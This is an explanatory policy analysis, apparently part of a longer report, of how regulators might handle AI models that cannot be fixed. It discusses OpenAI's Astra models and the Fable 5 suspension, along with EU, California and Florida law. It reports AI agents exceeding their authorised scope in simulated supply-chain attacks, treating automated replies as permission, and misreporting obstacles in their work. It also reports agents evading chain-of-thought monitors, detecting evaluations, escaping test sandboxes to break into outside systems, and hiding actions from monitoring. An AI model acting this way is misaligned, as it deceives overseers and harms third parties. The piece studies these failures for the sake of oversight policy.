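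Whether OpenAI chose this fault depends partly on what counts as choosing. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI said it did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning. But it did choose to build Astra with looped Transformers, which pass a signal through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. A regulator could forbid such a design, as the FTC forbade Amazon's double-stacked button. But the ban would help only with models not yet trained, because a company cannot change a finished model's design and keep its weights.

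### Half the flags, and more than four times the attacks

OpenAI also claimed that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. When the company simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a different result in a narrower test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes scenarios based on recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real outside targets during security tests. AISI gave each model a security exercise and checked whether it also attacked simulated software outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol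 in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, to measure what the model would attempt. Customers have those filters, so they should not expect a rate of 29.2%. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, which AISI regards as the main limitation of its results. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions explain only part of the behaviour.

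Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that probably nobody had read the request. OpenAI's training may have taught the model to ask without teaching it to wait for a real answer. A person who replied "no" might have stopped some of the attacks, but AISI's figures do not cover that case.

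OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be right, since a model may behave better than its predecessor on everyday coding and worse on rare tasks that elicit attacks. The flags may also overstate the improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves in 200 of 10,000 tasks and the monitors catch 80% of the cases, producing 160 flags. If Astra misbehaves in 160 tasks but writes less in its chain of thought, the monitors might catch only 50%, producing 80 flags. Flags would halve while misbehaviour fell by only a fifth. The monitors can also see a model's actions, which Astra cannot leave out. But a fall in flags is still weaker evidence of a repair when OpenAI reports in the same document that the model has become harder to monitor.

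### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back for instructions.

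Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The trade-off is probably with persistence, as OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex tasks with less human help. If a customer asks an agent to book a venue and the company's payment card has expired, a persistent agent finds another card in the files and finishes the job, while a cautious one stops and asks. Customers want an agent that gets past small obstacles, but rewarding finished tasks can also favour overstepping and hiding it, as in the example of the negotiating agent.

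According to Jain, GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standards both for staying within its authorisation and for reporting its work to the user. OpenAI set those standards itself and could have lowered them. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so withholding the newer model did not leave them without a product. A company whose only model had failed the same tests would have had a much stronger reason to release it.

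A developer that withholds a model can still keep the base model from pretraining, the most expensive part of training. It can then look for the cause of the fault in the later stages and repeat those stages with different scores or examples. OpenAI probably did something like this, since it released a successor only seven weeks later, on 17 November.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra's release does and doesn't settle

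Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra and the accompanying GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on this behavior, headed "Blocker Deception".

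That is close to one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. But OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with the withheld model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the company reduced the fault enough to meet its earlier standard or accepted more of it this time. Misreporting also varies in seriousness. For example, failing to mention that a file was missing is less serious than denying having deleted it.

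OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Thezvi sees the similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects a model that detects tests more often to seem better aligned in them than it is. His inference is uncertain, since the open-weight models described earlier did not all look safer when they detected a test, but the scores alone aren't enough to refute it.

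### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also paused training of some of its models twice between July and October. Both pauses followed incidents in which its models reached external systems. Florida has cited these events in asking a court to halt OpenAI's model development.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the earlier pause. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Meanwhile, its engineers isolated the research computers more strictly and extended the monitoring. The new monitors first inspect the model's internal activity, a check that does not depend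 on what the model writes. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental ones.

The second pause in training began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. OpenAI said the exercise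 had not found a route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, but this does not rule out a more difficult one.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

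In August OpenAI also applied its alignment training at more stages, but the September pause ended after repairs to the systems around the models. Engineers can correct a configuration error, much as Amazon's designers could correct a button. Nobody had to show that the research model no longer tended to look for a way out. The pauses do show that a developer can stop training at short notice, though at what OpenAI called great cost, and that an order to pause would be feasible. Choosing a condition for ending such a pause is harder, and OpenAI used one that it could meet.

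### How a label changed the food and not just the shopper

Disclosure can lead buyers to choose another product, or lead the maker to change the product so that it has less to disclose. Trans fat is the best-known example of the second effect. Food companies made artificial trans fat by treating vegetable oil with hydrogen, which gave a cheap solid fat that kept well but raised the risk of heart disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required companies to state the amount on packaged food from January 2006, though they could print zero if a serving contained less than half a gram.

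Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019) combined 60 studies of food labels in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*. Labels reduced buyers' intake of calories by 6.6% and of total fat by 10.6%. They also reduced the artificial trans fat in products by 64.3%, so even shoppers who never read a label ate less of it. That effect is large, but the figure comes from only three studies, and companies were under other pressure to cut trans fat. Denmark had capped it in 2003, New York City restricted it in restaurants from 2007, and there had been lawsuits. Labels reduced the sodium in products, which is harder to replace without changing the taste, by 8.9%.

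The FDA went further in 2015, when it ruled that the oils that were the main source of artificial trans fat were no longer generally recognised as safe and gave companies three years to remove them. Most companies had already shown they could manage without these oils, which made a ban much easier to justify and obey.

A model such as GPT-6 Astra lacks most of what made the trans-fat label effective.

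| | Trans fat | Astra's tendency to exceed its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Grams per serving, which a laboratory can check | Rates that depend on the scenario, the filters and whether the model detects the test |
| Substitute | Other fats, already on sale | No training method known to remove the tendency reliably |
| A good result to advertise | Less than half a gram counts as zero | No agreed rate that counts as none |
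| Who bears the harm | Mostly the person who eats the food | Often an organisation that never bought the model |

### When the recipe cannot change and the buyer is not at risk

A developer that has to publish a fault it cannot repair can withhold the model, add filters and monitors, or look for tests on which the model does better. The last option is the only one that doesn't help the public, and a disclosure mandate encourages it unless the law or an outside evaluator specifies the tests. A published fault can also be evidence in a later lawsuit, because the company can no longer claim it didn't know about the fault. That gives the company a reason to be careful, but also a reason to test less.

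Buyers could still put pressure on the developer by choosing another model, but they may have little reason to do so. Suppose a firm saves $50,000 a year with an agent that rarely stops to ask, and the agent's overstepping causes other organisations an expected $80,000 of damage. The firm still gains by using the agent, even if its manager has read all of OpenAI's disclosure. It would switch only if it had to pay for the damage, or if it feared the agent would misreport work done for the firm itself. Disclosure should therefore work better against misreporting, which hurts the customer, than against attacks on outsiders.

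A label could not have warned the people harmed in the worst of these incidents, because no product was on sale. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal evaluation. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Rai attributes that incident to an experimental model. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

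Notices of that kind are probably the most useful disclosure for outsiders, because an organisation that learns of a break-in can check its records and close the gap. During its September exercise OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They did so after OpenAI informed them, which made other people safer without OpenAI needing to repair its model.

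### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and follow it;
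- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' part in them;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- regularly send that office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

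The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the civil penalty in the Amazon case.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar plan. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that dropped this prohibition, leaving mainly a disclosure law.

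The definitions limit how much either law would reveal about a case like Astra. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An agent that enters another company's systems and causes modest damage may fall outside that definition. Developers must publish a report when they release a model, so GPT-6.1 Astra never required one. Any internal-use summary that covered it would go to the state, not the public.

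SB 53 goes somewhat beyond disclosure, because it requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If OpenAI made Jain's bar a condition for release in its framework and then released a model that failed to meet it, the company could face a penalty. But the Act lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company under commercial pressure could therefore lower the bar without breaking the law.

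### Whether anyone can check the disclosures

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examine whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing would work for AI. They warn that a proposal may not match the harm it is meant to address, and that its goals may conflict in practice. For all four approaches, they also find it unclear which part of government should enforce the rules, how to stop their scope from growing, and which measurements to use when researchers have not agreed on any.

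Their warning about measurements applies to Astra. If a law required OpenAI to publish how often its model exceeds its scope, the company could honestly give a figure from its 54,000 coding tasks while AISI's figure supported the opposite conclusion. It would help to list the conditions next to each figure, including whether the filters were on and whether the model showed signs of recognising the test. A regulator could also require results on a common set of scenarios from an outside body. But AISI cautions that testing for failures seen in earlier models will not reveal new ones, and it calls finding new ones an open technical problem.

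The institutional obstacle may be easier to overcome, since it is mostly a matter of money and access. METR and Redwood found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring by examining its internal system, and nobody could have found it from a published framework. California has assigned its incident reports to an office whose main experience is with fires, floods and earthquakes. The office could hire people who can do this kind of review, but SB 53 does not give it the power to order a model off the market.

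## Orders to withdraw a model: the EU AI Act and the US suspension of Claude Fable 5

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to take a model off the market, which California's emergency office cannot do. The Commission has not yet used this power. The US government has already forced a leading model offline with an export-control order, which made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Orders to withdraw a model seem well suited to a developer that cannot repair it.

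### The duty of care in Article 55

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of those with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs to this group, a threshold ten times lower than California's. The law's text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, gives these developers four duties:

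- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure behind it, against cyberattack.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of care, so a developer that finds an unwanted goal in its model can comply without removing the goal, provided other measures reduce the risk enough. The article does not specify how much the risk must fall.

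Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to help developers meet these duties, and the EU published it in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

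The Code's safety and security chapter covers risks that a developer cannot reduce to an acceptable level. A signatory sets a risk limit in advance, with a margin for measurement error, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is within that limit. If the risk is too high, the signatory has to add safeguards and, as necessary, hold the model back, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, and then assess the risk again. A signatory that cannot repair its model has therefore promised to withhold it unless other safeguards are enough, much as OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra under its own standards.

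This arrangement is weak because the developer sets the limit and does most of the measuring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as evaluation results.

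### From a question to a recall

The Commission has five main powers over these developers, apart from fines. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the articles that provide them, and the European Commission's *Article 93* contains the text of the last three.

1. Information. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and answers, and can fine a developer for false, incomplete or misleading ones.
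2. Evaluation. Under Article 92, it can test the model or have experts test it, and the developer must give them access.
3. Dialogue. Before it requests any measure under Article 93, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
4. Mitigation. The Commission can request measures to reduce the risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.
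5. Removal. The Commission can request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also disables or takes back what customers already have.

These measures are called requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission would normally work through the list in order, but Article 93 does not require it to, and the dialogue is optional. The article requires an evaluation before the Commission can request mitigation, but for a withdrawal or recall it requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this means the Commission needs less evidence to remove a model than to request safeguards. A court would probably not read the article that way, since EU law expects a regulator to choose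 the mildest measure that works.

For a developer that cannot repair its model, the dialogue may matter most. The developer could commit to limiting who uses the model, logging its actions and stopping it when a monitor raises an alarm, and an inspector could check each of these commitments. It should not commit to removing the unwanted goal, and the Commission should not accept such a commitment, because neither could tell whether the developer had kept it.

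### One warning and several rounds of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, four weeks after its powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

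On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents with OpenAI's agents. The company had recently confirmed that agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and researchers had just published an account of an attack in May on RubyGems, a site that distributes software to programmers. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

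The Commission's AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November it sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

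In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. About five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it had therefore publicly used only the first of its five powers.

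Part of the delay comes from the companies' lack of knowledge. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission receives incident reports but has no overall picture. Companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, she said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), and the Commission has learned of some cases from the press. Slow reporting is a separate problem and easier to punish. Regnier would not say when the Commission received OpenAI's report about the Graz wiki, though OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about it weeks before they confirmed it publicly.

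Virkkunen also told reporters that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market (AWP, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Code allows a company to release a dangerous model if safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The Code's rule is better, because hers would penalise a company for admitting a danger but not a rival that never looked for one.

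### Fable 5 goes offline

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93. The government instead used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, against two versions of the same Anthropic model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

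| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 11 June | Amazon gave officials a report on a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The government barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
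| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

The administration feared that hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards, or jailbreak them, and use their hacking capabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House (PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*). At least five other companies also called officials (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but the company refused (The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*).

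In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. According to this source, the company could have repaired the safeguard or taken the model down, and the government acted because Anthropic would do neither. A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the problem. Another account from Anthropic's side was that the government had known about the release in advance and had not objected. The sources are all anonymous and each speaks for one side, so it is hard to know how much of the dispute was about the safeguard and how much was about poor relations between the company and the government.

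The order arrived at about 5:20 on a Friday afternoon and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. It covered every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone by 10 p.m. Its older models stayed on sale. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes the shutdown as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

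Anthropic's defence was that the whole industry shared the weakness. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could already do the same things, and that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". After two weeks of tests, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report.

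Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could have repeated the comparison. If the result is right, the suspension prevented little harm, because anyone who wanted the same help could get it elsewhere. The government may still have been right to worry, because on the day of the order officials could not rule out that the method would unlock abilities that Fable 5 had and other models lacked. They may have needed a few days to find out, though probably not almost three weeks.

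### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming work. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which makes the need for a suspension less clear.

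The company also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, inform officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Severity would depend on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on such a scale, at least on the first criterion.

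Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" when he let Mythos 5 return to selected users, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company about to do that could hardly leave its best product switched off while it argued about whether the order was justified. The order worked partly because of this pressure, which would have been just as strong if the government had been mistaken.

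Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Article 93 comes closer to that than a letter that gives no details of the concern. It is also much slower. US officials went from a phone call to a shutdown in about a day, while the Commission took about three months from its first questions to the reported plan for formal proceedings.

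### What would carry over to an unwanted goal

The Fable 5 case was about what people could get the model to do, and nobody claimed that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. A shutdown would work just as well against an unwanted goal, because Anthropic switched the model off within five hours without needing to know the cause of the problem.

Getting a model reinstated would be much harder if it had been withdrawn because of an unwanted goal. Anthropic had a specific method to defend against, so it could try that method on the new classifier many times and count the failures. With an unwanted goal, an inspector would have no known prompts to try and would have to look for misbehaviour in ordinary work. The rarer the misbehaviour, the more tests this takes. To be 95% sure that the model acts on the goal in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, the inspector would need about 30,000 tasks without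 an incident. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* tasks would be 0.9999^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 tasks.

An automated system could run that many tests, but the calculation depends on the inspector recognising misbehaviour and the model not recognising that it is being tested.

Classifiers would also help less. Anthropic's new classifier screens for a particular kind of request, but a model with an unwanted goal might act on it after a harmless request. The developer would have to monitor the model's own actions instead, and OpenAI has reported that its monitors work less well on GPT-6 Astra than on an earlier model.

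A government that suspended a model over an unwanted goal might have no sensible condition for lifting the suspension. It could keep the model off the market indefinitely, allow it back for narrow uses, or accept weaker evidence than it had wanted. The developer could also abandon the model and train another, as OpenAI seems to have partly done after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Copies, customers and rivals

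Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because the model ran only on its own computers and those of a few cloud companies. Arab48 explains that an open licence does not exempt a developer from the Act's duties if its model has systemic risk. So the Commission could order a developer that has published its model's weights to stop offering the download, but it could not collect the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies would also remain if a court ordered the developer to delete its own, as the FTC has done with other companies' algorithms.

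A withdrawal under Article 93 is also limited to the EU market, so an agent running on a computer in California can still reach a server in Austria. Removing a model from that market protects Europeans fairly well if the model gives bad advice, but much less if it breaks into other people's systems.

Anthropic complained that the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but those people had had it for three days and could go back to what they used the week before. A model that has been on sale for a year would be harder to remove. If a city's ambulance service uses one to sort emergency calls and a regulator switches it off on a Friday evening, some callers may wait longer, and the withdrawal could do more harm than the fault. Knowing this, a regulator would hesitate, and the developer might count on that hesitation.

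Customers can reduce the problem. Cornelißen advises companies to treat the loss of a model in the EU as a separate risk, to build software that can switch models by changing a setting, and to test a replacement at least once. A regulator could also exempt essential users for a time, much as the Commerce Department let selected US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 first. That was reasonable when the danger came from outsiders misusing the model, but if the danger came from the model itself, an exemption would expose the users with the most to lose.

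The effect of a withdrawal also depends on what customers use instead. Suppose a hypothetical model handles a million tasks a day and causes harm in 30 of them. If a regulator withdraws it and 80% of the work moves to rival models that cause harm 25 times per million tasks, the rivals will cause 20 harmful incidents a day, so the withdrawal prevents only 10. If the rivals caused harm only 5 times per million tasks, it would prevent 26. An order against one model therefore makes most sense when the alternatives are measurably better, and Anthropic in effect complained that they were not measurably better.

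Models from several developers may also share unwanted goals, since they are trained in similar ways. The EU has an advantage here because its rules apply to every developer that sells in the EU, and its August requests went to Chinese companies as well as others. The Commission could run the same tests on all the leading models before it acted against one. The US order applied to a single company. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that commentators worry US developers will now become more cautious and lose ground to Chinese ones. That worry is speculative, but it supports common rules more than it counts against withdrawals.

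### Harm before there is a product

Withdrawing a model does nothing about harm that occurs before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated when the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. More than 700 agents took part. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, after a partner's configuration error gave it real internet access.

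Whether the AI Act covers such cases is disputed. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a separate provision excludes them from the whole Act. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

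The wording partly supports both sides. Article 55 obliges developers to mitigate risks that come from the "development" of a model, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the article applies only to models that meet a definition that excludes those still in research. These provisions could be reconciled by requiring a developer to control the risks of developing a model that it already sells or later sells. That would exclude a purely experimental model that never reaches the market, however much damage it did. The Commission's reading is more useful to the public but further from the text, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

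Even if the Commission wins, it can remove a model only from the market, not from the developer's laboratory. It could more plausibly use its power to request mitigation, such as better isolation of test computers or outside checks on them. OpenAI showed it can do this kind of work when it rebuilt much of its isolation and monitoring during its two pauses. The US order did restrict use inside Anthropic, but only by employees who were foreign nationals, and an employee's nationality does not affect whether an agent escapes from a test. To protect outsiders from a model still in development, an authority would need the power to stop training or testing. By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the US government had ordered a developer to stop either.

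## Florida's request that a court halt OpenAI's model development

On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction forbidding OpenAI to develop new models without independent safeguards and approval. The injunction would last until the end of his lawsuit against the company. Neither the Commission nor the US government has issued such an order. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI's leaders have admitted they cannot control what they are building, and that a court should therefore stop them.

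### Six orders

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors read the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT, and on 1 June 2026 Uthmeier sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair practices (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*). The others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance (harm to the public at large). The state wants damages, OpenAI's profits from the conduct, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

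OpenAI tried to move the case to a federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to the state court in Highlands County. Uthmeier filed his 39-page motion for the injunction there. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists the six orders he wants.

| Order sought | What OpenAI would have to do |
|---|---|
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, and warn of its faults | Rewrite advertising and notices |
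| Collect no data from children under 13 without written notice | Identify the children and change how it stores data |
| Stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida | Check ages and locations, and close accounts |
| Stop claiming human attributes that ChatGPT lacks | Rewrite notices, and change how the model refers to itself |
| Stop prolonging conversations to hold users' attention | Change the app, and train or instruct the model |
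| Develop no model without independent safeguards and approval | Satisfy an outside approver, or stop development |

OpenAI could obey the first three by changing its notices and software, much as Amazon changed its pages, although age checks make mistakes. The next two also affect how the model behaves. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida objects to ChatGPT's use of the first person. The model calls itself "I" because training taught it to answer as an assistant. Engineers could instruct it not to, and an inspector could count the lapses. OpenAI could probably reduce the habit but might not eliminate it.

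The last order forbids an activity that OpenAI can stop, and doesn't require the company to repair anything. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Uthmeier filed the motion, and it resumed three days later on its own judgement. Under the order, an outsider would have decided whether training could resume.

### Admitted inability as a reason to stop

Uthmeier argues that OpenAI sells a service "without fully knowing how it works". He says its leaders have described the danger as grave and have called on governments to act because companies will not stop by themselves, so a court would only be doing what they asked. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast", the state's lawyers wrote, alluding to Odysseus, whose sailors bound him so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them.

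Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* gives three of the statements Florida cites, all from September 2026.

- Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control.
- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay: "I believe broader interventions are required."
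- Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human ratings and had recently joined OpenAI's board, saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. He thought OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

These statements vary in strength as admissions. Altman set a condition without admitting that OpenAI had failed to meet it. Pachocki's remark supports rules for every developer at least as well as it supports halting one. Only Christiano came close to saying that OpenAI cannot control a catastrophic risk, and he was forecasting the company's progress, as a director with good reason to be candid. His statement is still unusual evidence, because a defendant's directors seldom tell the public that the company is failing to control such a risk.

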